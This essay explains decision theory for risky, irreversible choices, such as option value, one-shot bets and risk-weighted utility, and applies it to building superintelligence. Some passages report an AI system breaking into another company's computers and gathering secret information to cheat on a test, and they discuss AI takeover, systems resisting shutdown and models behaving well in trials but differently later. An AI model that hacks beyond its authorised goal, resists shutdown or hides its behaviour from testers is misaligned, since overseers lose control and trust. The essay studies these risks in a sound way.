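# Irreversibility, one-shot gambles and the precautionary principle applied to advanced AI

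## Why advanced AI is called a gamble

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Their leaders and many outside researchers expect great benefits if the attempt goes well, but some of them also think it could kill everyone if it goes badly, which is why it is called a gamble. Decision theorists, economists and regulators have rules for choosing under risk, but many of these rules suit bets that people can repeat, insure against or reverse. It is an open question whether a bet that humanity can lose only once calls for different rules. People also disagree about whether building superintelligence is such a bet.

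### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström begins with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close family members when a bridge ahead starts to rise to let a ship through. The driver, annoyed at the delay, offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of ending in a crash that kills everyone aboard. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would refuse.

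The passenger is right to refuse, as an expected value calculation shows. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that expresses how likely an outcome is. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the passenger has 40 years left to live and values a minute saved as much as a minute of life. The jump then offers a 99% chance of gaining five minutes, an expected gain of 4.95 minutes, and a 1% chance of losing 40 years, an expected loss of 0.4 years, or about 146 days. The passenger should refuse unless the risk of a crash is below roughly one in four million.

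Häggström compares the taxi example to a decision that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 about whether to release GPT-5, then the company's next model. The aim was again harmless, a useful product for many millions of customers. The feared outcome was an AI able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and perhaps to kill them all. Häggström argues that in both cases the bad outcome is many orders of magnitude worse than the intended outcome is good.

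He also lists three differences. The taxi passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The potential benefits and harms are far greater with AI. Five minutes is trivial compared with what GPT-5 might do for people, and the four lives in the car are few compared with eight billion. Finally, the driver asks his passengers, while Altman asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking.

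Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. That is plausible for the lack of consent. It is less obvious for the unknown probability, since the true figure could be far below 1% as well as far above it. Not knowing the probability favours restraint if waiting would bring better knowledge or if, as Häggström believes, whoever creates a risk ought to show that it is small. The size of the stakes is also a weak reason for restraint, because multiplying the gain and the loss by the same number doesn't change the sign of the expected value. The jump is foolish because five minutes is so little compared with a life, and someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will say that the taxi analogy makes the gain too small relative to the loss.

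Häggström calculates that if a release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. But the release would kill either everyone or no one, and after one bad result nobody would be left to repeat the bet, so the outcomes could not average out. Häggström takes the figure seriously but does not base a prohibition on it alone, because decision theorists disagree about how far to trust the product of a tiny probability and an enormous loss.

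OpenAI released GPT-5, and no catastrophe followed. By November 2026, it had moved on by more than a full generation, to the model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The safe outcome is only weak evidence about the risk OpenAI took with GPT-5, because a driver who jumps bridges at a 1% risk of crashing still lands safely 99 times in 100. Häggström's worry is partly that a company takes a small risk again with each release, and these risks add up.

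Häggström knows of one striking precedent, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project (the American programme to build the atomic bomb) wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found ignition very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead without knowing what physicists know now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Häggström sees a similarity to 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report in which its staff judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that the risks needed more research. The physicists had the advantage that their question had a fixed answer, which a good enough calculation could find before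 the test, while nobody has a comparable calculation for an AI model.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Current AI is very capable but uneven. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. So superintelligence does not exist yet, but development is speeding up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The evaluation group METR's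 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but judged that they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for the automation of AI research.

The fear is mostly about the successors to these models. Häggström reduces it to three claims: people can build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world; they may do so fairly soon; and such a machine may pursue its own goals at the expense of human welfare unless its makers prevent this. Preventing it is the task of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If alignment fails in a superintelligence, the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of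 humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes a world in which people survive but never regain control of their future.

There is some evidence of misbehaviour on a much smaller scale. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the system had gone to extremes in pursuit of a narrow testing goal and had found secret information it could use to cheat. Some researchers dislike the word "rogue" here, since humans had set the goal. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards of the public product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is an improvement in one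 kind of behaviour, but it can't show how a system far more capable than its testers would act.

Estimates of the danger vary widely, even among insiders. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the risk that AI kills all humans over the next decade at more than 10%. He called the risk from current models low, but said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI beyond human abilities would obey its creators. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He gave a figure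 of 10% within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another. The institute's researchers are more pessimistic than either man and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Some critics have dismissed such warnings as a way to stir up excitement about the industry's products.

These figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's covers a fixed period, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence within it, while MIRI's judgment assumes that someone does. A person could consistently put the risk for the decade at 10% and the risk if someone does build superintelligence much higher. All the figures are degrees of confidence, because there are no past cases to count. Hinton's two answers suggest how unsure even an expert may be of such estimates.

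### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Nautilus, 2023) that building superintelligence, even with safety work, amounts to playing Russian roulette with humanity, "with a live round in almost every chamber". The philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly rejects the Russian roulette comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He instead compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to undergo risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

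The Russian roulette comparison implies very bad odds. Five rounds in a six-chamber revolver, a fair reading of "almost every chamber", give an 83% chance of death, compared with 17% for one round. Hunt and Yampolskiy think the odds are this bad because they believe nobody can control a superintelligence, even in principle. Control would require people to explain and predict its choices, and to verify both the explanations and the predictions. They argue that people cannot do this for a mind far beyond their own.

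But the more important disagreement is about what happens to someone who declines the gamble. A player who puts the revolver down is unharmed, and Hunt and Yampolskiy accordingly write that there is no hurry to develop superintelligence. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who will die without an operation. About 170,000 people already die each day, and he thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent most such deaths. He maintains that building it reasonably soon is justified even under highly pessimistic assumptions about the odds. If he is right, better estimates of those odds would not by themselves settle the disagreement.

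Bostrom's surgery analogy is weakened by the fact that disease and ageing kill individuals but don't wipe out the species, as a failed AI launch could. The analogy therefore fits best if one counts only the people alive today, as Bostrom does in this paper. Häggström's reply, *Full speed ahead!*, objects to that restriction and to Bostrom's silence about consent, which a surgeon would normally need.

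### Four questions to keep apart

The taxi, revolver and operating table examples all involve a risk of death, but they pose different problems, and it is easy to switch from one to another without noticing. Calling AI a gamble can raise any of four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

- Can the loss be undone? A loss is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost close to the whole stake. Extinction is irreversible. A faulty product that its maker can withdraw the following week usually is not.

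- Can the bet be repeated? A one-shot gamble is a risky choice that cannot be repeated, so that good and bad results never average out. This is a separate matter from reversibility. People who cross a busy road risk an irreversible loss, and they cross thousands of times. A particular house may come up for sale only once, yet a buyer who regrets the purchase can sell it again.

- How likely is the loss? Irreversibility alone doesn't make a risk worth worrying about. Häggström would let the taxi driver try a manoeuvre whose chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, since crossing a street is far more dangerous than that.

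- What does refusing the bet cost? It costs five minutes in the taxi, nothing in Russian roulette and the patient's life in the surgery case. Refusing may also mean no more than postponing: the taxi passenger who says no still crosses the canal, once the bridge comes down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for something similar in September 2026, when he argued that even an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

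## What makes a decision irreversible, and when waiting is worth its cost

The extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei asked for is worth having only if it leads to a better decision or a safer system. Its value also depends on how hard it would be to correct a mistake after the launch.

### Degrees of irreversibility

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), points out that every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. The term is useful only for lasting effects that people would want to reverse, and even then it depends on how much reversing them would cost. People can often restore a lost forest, at considerable expense, but cannot bring back people killed by air pollution.

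Reversibility is a matter of degree, so any definition needs a cutoff. Here, a decision counts as irreversible if undoing its effects would mean losing nearly everything that was at stake. For example, if a country could take its power grid back from a faulty AI system only by going without electricity for years, that failure would count as irreversible, even though engineers could in principle fix it.

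Permanence alone doesn't make a loss important. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein notes, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. If permanence mattered only because it makes a serious harm worse, a rule for irreversible harm would just be part of a rule for catastrophic or significant harm.

He distinguishes two further senses of irreversibility. Economists apply the term to commitments that people cannot recover, such as money spent on advertising, because whoever makes them gives up the chance to act on later information. Environmental ethicists apply it to the loss of things without a substitute, such as a species. Money doesn't replace such things, though their value is not infinite and people regularly trade them off against other goods. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses. The ethical sense helps explain why extinction would be so bad, but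 only the economic sense gives a method for deciding when to wait.

Inaction can also cause irreversible losses. A species may die out while officials study whether to protect it. In climate policy, greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, but the money spent on cutting emissions is also gone for good, and a switch to nuclear power may bring lasting risks. Sunstein concludes that regulators are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". If a superintelligence could have cured a disease, the deaths from that disease during a delay are also irreversible. Showing that a launch would be irreversible is therefore not enough to justify delay, because the decision requires comparing the size and probability of the losses on each side.

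### What waiting buys

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging, without yet knowing what either choice would be worth. If the authorities keep the forest, they can still log it next year, but they can't undo the logging. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should count this loss of options against logging. Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result the same year. Sunstein reports that Fisher later gave a general form of the argument, in which a reversible alternative has an extra value, the option value of waiting, when future costs and benefits are uncertain, time may reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible.

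For example, a project might gain 100 with probability 0.7 and lose 150 with probability 0.3. Its owner can go ahead now or wait. Waiting cuts the possible gain to 90 but reveals whether the project will gain or lose, so the owner can drop a losing project and lose nothing.

| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A bad result is final, and waiting reveals the outcome | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 | 0.7 × 90 = 63 |
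| The owner can undo a bad result for a loss of 20, and waiting reveals the outcome | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64 | 0.7 × 90 = 63 |
| A bad result is final, and waiting teaches nothing | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 | 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 150 = 18 |

When a bad result is final and waiting reveals the outcome, waiting is better by 38. If the owner can undo a bad result cheaply, acting now is slightly better, because the owner can find out by trying. Acting now is also better if waiting reveals nothing, even though a bad result is still permanent. Irreversibility therefore favours delay only when delay brings knowledge. The chapter *Quasi-option value* in the OECD's cost-benefit manual likewise says that nothing is gained by delay if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

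Economists use "option value" for two different amounts, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The first is the value of learning to someone who is waiting anyway. In the example, this is 45, the difference between waiting with knowledge (63) and waiting without it (18). The second is the net gain from waiting, which is 38. It is lower by 7, the expected loss from a 70% chance of losing 10 through delay. That loss of 10 is itself irreversible, and it is counted in the same way as any other loss.

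Waiting remains the better choice even if these numbers change quite a lot. Delay could cut the gain from 100 to 36 and waiting would still be slightly better. The knowledge gained by waiting can also be imperfect, since a test that classed good and bad projects correctly 65% of the time would be just enough. The loss need not be irreversible by the definition above either, because waiting is better if undoing a bad result costs more than about 23, far less than the whole stake of 150.

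Waiting can also be worthwhile when it reveals nothing. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* gives two reasons why delay might be better than acting now. People may expect to make a better-informed decision later, or they may expect the action itself to improve. If the owner of the project learned nothing but used the time to raise the chance of success from 70% to 73%, waiting would still be better than acting now. Much of the case for more alignment work relies on the second reason, since its supporters hope to make a superintelligence less dangerous as well as to learn how dangerous it would be. Irreversibility therefore favours delay where delay brings knowledge or better odds, which slightly amends the lesson of the table.

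None of this supports a permanent ban. In the OECD's own example, a forest might turn out to contain very valuable genetic information, or not. Someone who waits keeps the forest if it proves valuable, for a total of 320, and otherwise clears it for farming, for a total of 140. Someone who promises today never to clear it gets the same 320 in the good case but only 60 in the bad one. Waiting is never worse than permanent preservation, because it includes the choice to go on preserving. (Whether a pause on AI would in fact end is another matter.)

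Few people have measured option value, so it is unclear how much it matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but much less than a better estimate of the forest's ordinary benefits would justify. By contrast, in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people implicitly wanted for giving up the chance to learn for another year was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents.

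### When the prospect of learning favours going faster

The forest and the project are all-or-nothing choices. Often, though, the choice is how much to do, such as how much carbon to emit or how many tasks to hand over to machines. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better knowledge can favour doing either less or more in the meantime.

Epstein's test uses a function J(x, p), the best result people can expect in the future if they do an amount x today and later hold beliefs p about the danger. The slope of J with respect to x measures how much one more unit today improves or worsens that result. If the slope is a concave function of p, meaning that its graph bends downwards, better information favours doing less today, and if it is convex, better information favours doing more. People cannot know today which way the news will go, so better information leaves their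 average later belief unchanged but spreads the possible beliefs out towards "surely dangerous" and "surely safe". Spreading out the input of a concave function lowers its average value, which makes an extra unit today less attractive.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich applied this test to a good that may turn out to be toxic. People consume it in two periods, and in the second they suffer damage in proportion to the total that has built up. The prospect of learning more about the danger has two opposing effects on consumption in the first period. People who will know more later will handle the danger better, so they will be better off in future and have less reason to cut consumption now. But they may also learn that the danger is severe, and prudent people consume less now to prepare for that possibility.

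Which effect is larger depends on the utility function v, which measures how much people value consumption. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how strongly they dislike risk, and absolute prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a future risk makes them save. Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces consumption today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For the most common family of utility functions, this condition holds when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. (At exactly 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last.) Published estimates of the coefficient run from 0.1 to 100, so the theory gives no general answer about whether to slow down.

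Irreversibility itself still favours caution. In their simulations, Gollier and colleagues compared a world with no learning to one with a fairly informative signal. With a coefficient of 0.5, learning cut the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. With a coefficient of 2, learning raised consumption when people could remove the stock. When they could not, irreversibility counteracted this effect, and learning raised consumption in some cases and lowered it in others.

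Other economists think the exceptions are rarer than this suggests. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that caution can be right even where the earlier papers' sufficient conditions for it fail. They consider the genuine exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. The disagreement is partly about scope, because Gollier and colleagues ask when better information favours caution whatever form the information takes. A condition that strict can fail even if caution is right in most real cases.

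Launching an AI system that could take control of the world is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the simple result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry applies. The gradual spread of ordinary AI through the economy is more like the toxic good. Someone who expects to understand the harms much better in five years may reasonably use more AI now, provided people can still cut back then.

### Waiting while a rival goes ahead

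The analysis so far has assumed that the owner of the project is free to wait, but an AI company may not be if a competitor will launch anyway. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to build an AI that far surpasses people. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would harm both players equally.

Suppose, using the numbers from the table, that a company is sure its rival will launch now if it does not. Launching first is still worth 25. Waiting is worth −45, because the company still bears the 30% risk of losing 150 but has no share in the gain. Launching is therefore better by 70. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, a loss of 1,500, launching would be worth −380 and waiting −450. The difference would still be 70, because the larger loss lowers both values equally. The company would launch even though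 it expected a terrible result, a situation that Tan calls the "suicide region". He finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, and that even a smaller disaster along the way would not stop the race.

This bleak result rests on strong assumptions. The catastrophe would no longer fully cancel out if the rival also held back or launched a safer system, or if the company that came second still did well. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice players face before a race begins, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Which model fits better depends on whether the companies see their rivals' launches as inevitable. Tan's result does show that a delay can be worth nothing to each company individually even when it is worth a lot to everyone together.

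Racers in that position may gain by giving up flexibility, contrary to the usual advice to keep options open. Sunstein calls this "precommitment value" and gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Similarly, a binding agreement between two AI companies to wait would remove their freedom to launch early and give them both time to learn.

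### Three steps in AI development

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, is irreversible because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer that holds the weights back can still publish them later. In the meantime, it can learn a good deal by offering the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Of the decisions about AI, this one most resembles choosing whether to cut down a redwood forest, since waiting keeps both options open and acting does not. But an irreversible act need not cause serious harm, and publishing the weights of a weak model is little cause for worry. Holding back also has drawbacks. It prevents outside researchers from examining the weights, and it protects little if someone else has already published an equally capable model.

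Deploying a system that could resist shutdown may be irreversible even if the operator has an off switch, because the switch is most likely to fail when the operator needs it. Suppose the loss from a bad result is 20 if shutdown works and 150 if it doesn't. Deploying now is then better than waiting only if the operator is more than 97% sure that shutdown would work on a system that had gone wrong. Successful shutdowns of well-behaved systems are poor evidence for that. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the deployment as reversible just because a switch exists, unless there is good reason to think the system could not, or would not, interfere with it.

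An economy can become dependent on AI gradually, without anyone deciding on a particular day that it should. A firm that hands its bookkeeping to an AI system could easily take it back the next month. Ten years later, the bookkeepers have retired, no one has trained new ones, and the firm's customers and suppliers have reorganised around AI as well. The combined change may be hard to reverse, even though each step was easy to reverse. A simple rule against irreversible acts would never apply, because no single act is irreversible. Waiting would also teach little, since many of the effects on work and skills appear only once people use AI widely.

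It might make more sense to pay to keep the decision reversible. Sunstein describes a similar proposal by the American judge Richard Posner, who argued that modest emissions cuts now buy an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. The equivalent for AI might be to keep training some people in skills that machines have taken over, or to maintain older systems that could run essential services. This would cost money every year and look like waste if nothing went wrong.

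### The Collingridge dilemma

The bookkeeping case is an example of a general problem that David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

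This is the main difficulty for the option value argument, which assumes that waiting brings knowledge. If knowledge comes only through use, waiting is worth 18 and acting now 25, as in the last row of the table. But use also raises the cost of turning back, perhaps from 20 in the first year to about 150 by the time the bad news arrives. Some of that rise is psychological. In a 1989 case about development in an unspoilt area, which Sunstein discusses, the judge Stephen Breyer observed that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once it is built. He thought courts should take this into account when deciding whether to halt work until officials had studied the environmental effects.

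Collingridge himself recommended trial and error in small steps, with decentralised decisions and flexible technologies, so that people could learn quickly and their mistakes would do little harm. In the example, suppose the owner first tries the project at a tenth of its full size, and the trial reveals whether it is good. If it is, the owner gains 10 from the trial and then nine-tenths of the delayed gain of 90, for a total of 91. If it is bad, the owner loses 15 and stops. The plan is worth 0.7 × 91 − 0.3 × 15, or about 59. That is nearly as good as the 63 from waiting when waiting reveals everything, and far better than 25 or 18.

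Much of AI development can proceed this way. A company can release a new product to a few thousand customers first, and a hospital can try a diagnostic system on one ward. But the method works only if a small trial shows what would happen at full scale and a failure in the trial is small. An AI able to take control of the world might meet neither condition. It could behave well in a trial and differently later, and if it did try to take control, it would hardly matter that it had only a thousand users. If the trial risks the full loss of 150, the plan is worth less than 19, and the owner would do better to launch outright. Developers of such a system would have to learn from weaker systems instead, and the value of waiting would depend on how much they could learn about stronger systems that way.

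## Decision rules for bets taken many times and for bets taken once

The figures of 63 for waiting and 25 for acting now are averages over several possible outcomes, but the project's owner will get only one of them. Acting now, for example, will bring either a gain of 100 or a loss of 150. One common argument for choosing by averages relies on the bet being repeated, so it gives little support for using them on a bet that humanity can lose only once.

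### The long-run argument

Suppose the owner had a thousand such projects, each with a 70% chance of success regardless of how the others turned out. About 700 would succeed. The average gain would be about 25 per project, and about 95% of the time it would be between 18 and 32, so the expected value would be a good forecast of what the owner would earn.

Suppose someone takes n independent bets of the same kind, each with expected value μ. By the law of large numbers, the probability that their average result lies within any fixed margin ε > 0 of μ approaches 1 as n grows. Someone who always takes the bet with the higher expected value will therefore almost certainly end up ahead of someone who always takes the other one, if both go on long enough.

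The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility" presents a version of the long-run argument for maximizing expected utility, taken from the mathematician William Feller, and raises three objections. First, people make many important choices, such as whom to marry, only a few times. Second, the bets may not be independent. For example, a patient who stays sick after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay sick after the next, because resistant bacteria may have spread. Third, even over a very long series of bets, a good average is highly probable but not certain.

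The law of large numbers is not useful for a single bet. When n is 1, the average result is the result of that one bet, which in the example differs from the expected value by 75 or 175.

A defender of the argument could reply that nobody makes just one choice in a lifetime. Choosing a career, a house and a medical treatment are different bets, but good and bad luck can average out across them. This averaging works as long as no single bet is much larger than all the others together. It fails when a possible outcome is extinction, because no other bet is large enough to make up for that loss.

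### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the American economist Paul Samuelson recalled offering some colleagues at lunch an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. One refused because he would feel a $100 loss more than a $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

A single bet has an expected gain of $50 and loses money half the time. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and lose money overall only if the colleague wins 33 or fewer, which happens about 0.04% of the time. The worst case is a loss of $10,000, with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>.

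Samuelson nevertheless thought his colleague was mistaken. He pointed out that the series still carried a tiny chance of loss, and that the largest possible loss grows with the number of bets. He then proved a theorem about people who maximise expected utility, which is expected value computed on a scale that reflects how much the outcomes matter to the chooser. If such a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, he should also refuse the series. After 99 bets, whatever he had won or lost, he would rather not take the hundredth, so 100 bets are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to one, which he refuses.

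Few people are cautious enough to meet the condition about wealth, because it would commit them to refusing very favourable bets. Someone who is equally averse to risk at every level of wealth and always refuses Samuelson's bet must also refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning any amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, gives a similar result by the economist Matthew Rabin. An expected utility maximiser who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich he was, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount.

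The colleague may have disliked falling below his present wealth. Suppose he counted each dollar below that level as 2.5 dollars. One bet would then be worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, and he would refuse it. Two bets would be worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = 25, and he would accept them, because a win in one could cover a loss in the other. The theorem doesn't apply to him, since he would take the single bet once he was $200 ahead. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series could be worth taking for someone who would accept the single bets at a higher income. So the colleague's two answers may have been consistent, although the law of large numbers alone doesn't justify them.

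Samuelson suggested that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Together, they have the same expected gain as the original single bet, $50, but lose money only 0.04% of the time and never lose more than $100. Similarly, an insurance company adds to its possible losses when it insures more ships, but dividing each risk among more people protects its owners. Nobody can divide the risk of launching an AI system that will kill either everyone or no one.

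### Expected utility without repetition

Expected utility has another defence, which makes no use of repetition. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered how a person should choose between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities. Modern versions of their theory use four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
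- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p at which B for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and some third outcome C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

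Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet these axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. This means each outcome x can be given a number u(x) such that the person always prefers the lottery with the larger sum p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …. The axioms all concern a single choice between lotteries, so anyone who rejects expected utility for one-shot gambles must reject at least one of them.

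The continuity axiom also provides a way to measure utility. Suppose human extinction has a utility of 0 and a flourishing future with a well-aligned superintelligence has a utility of 100. To find the utility of life roughly as it is now, we can ask someone what chance of flourishing would make a gamble between flourishing and extinction exactly as good as life now. If the answer is 85%, life now has a utility of 85 for that person, who should accept a launch with a 90% chance of success and refuse one with an 80% chance. Someone else might answer 99.9% and refuse both.

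On this view, fear of an irreparable loss needs no special decision rule because it is already part of the utilities. But the theorem doesn't show that people should maximise the expected number of lives saved, or any other quantity they care about. An expected utility maximiser can consider Häggström's one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone far worse than the certain loss of 8,000 people, for example because extinction would also prevent all later generations. Utilities measured this way make a person's choices consistent, but they don't show how much risk that person should be willing to take.

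Critics have rejected each of the axioms. Some deny completeness because they see no way to rank certain goods, such as the life of an ascetic monk and that of a happy libertine. The philosopher Warren Quinn challenged transitivity by imagining a man who receives $10,000 each time he turns up an electric shock machine by one of a thousand steps. The man can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers each setting to the one before, but he would rather be at zero than in agony at the top. Continuity fails if an outcome is infinitely good or bad, and some people think extinction is infinitely bad.

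The most important objection for one-shot gambles is to independence. The French economist Maurice Allais asked people to make two choices. In the first, between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, most people take the 10% chance. In the second, between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. If u₀, u₁ and u₅ are the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the first preference implies that 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ is greater than 0.11u₁ and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utilities can satisfy both.

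Defenders of expected utility often reply that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million brings regret, which makes it a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. This removes the contradiction. But if people can always redescribe outcomes this way, almost any set of choices will count as consistent.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that the Allais preferences can be rational as they stand. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a person has a utility function and also a risk function r, which expresses how much weight to give to the better outcomes of a gamble. To apply it, list the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The value of the gamble is

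u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one. Each gain is multiplied by r(p), where r is the risk function and p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p².

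With that function, a 90% chance of success gets a weight of 0.9² = 0.81. In the launch example, the gamble scores 0 + 0.81 × 100 = 81, which is less than the 85 for life as it is now. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would score it at 90 and launch.

This one choice can't show which theory is right. A person with the risk function p² would be indifferent between the launch and life as it is now if the launch had a 92.2% chance of success, because 0.922² is 0.85. An expected utility theorist would infer that life as it is now has a utility of 92.2 for her, and would agree that she should refuse a launch with a 90% chance. The theories differ only over combinations of choices, such as the choices in the Allais paradox or a series of bets.

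They do differ over Samuelson's bet. Suppose his colleague valued every dollar equally and had the risk function p². One bet would score −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, but a hundred bets would score about 4,155. He would be right to refuse one and accept a hundred, even though he would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth. But he would have to commit to all hundred at the start. If he could stop at any point, he would refuse the last bet when it came. Foreseeing this, he would refuse the one before it too, and so on back to the first, as in Samuelson's proof.

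Critics see this kind of inconsistency over time as the main weakness of Buchak's theory. Pettigrew (2022), who accepts the theory, answers them in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who will take two trips. On each trip she can visit a safe reserve, where she is certain to see 49 new species, or a risky one, where she will see either 100 or none, depending on whether the birds have begun to migrate. Exactly one of the two risky reserves will have birds, so visiting both would guarantee her 100 species. If Sheila is mildly cautious and takes the choices one at a time, she picks the safe reserve twice and sees 98. Pettigrew argues that if she knows about both choices in advance, she can plan ahead and see the 100, and that if she doesn't, she has done nothing irrational. Another objection is that people who follow Buchak's rule will sometimes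 turn down free information. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the rule with the case for waiting, because that case depends on learning.

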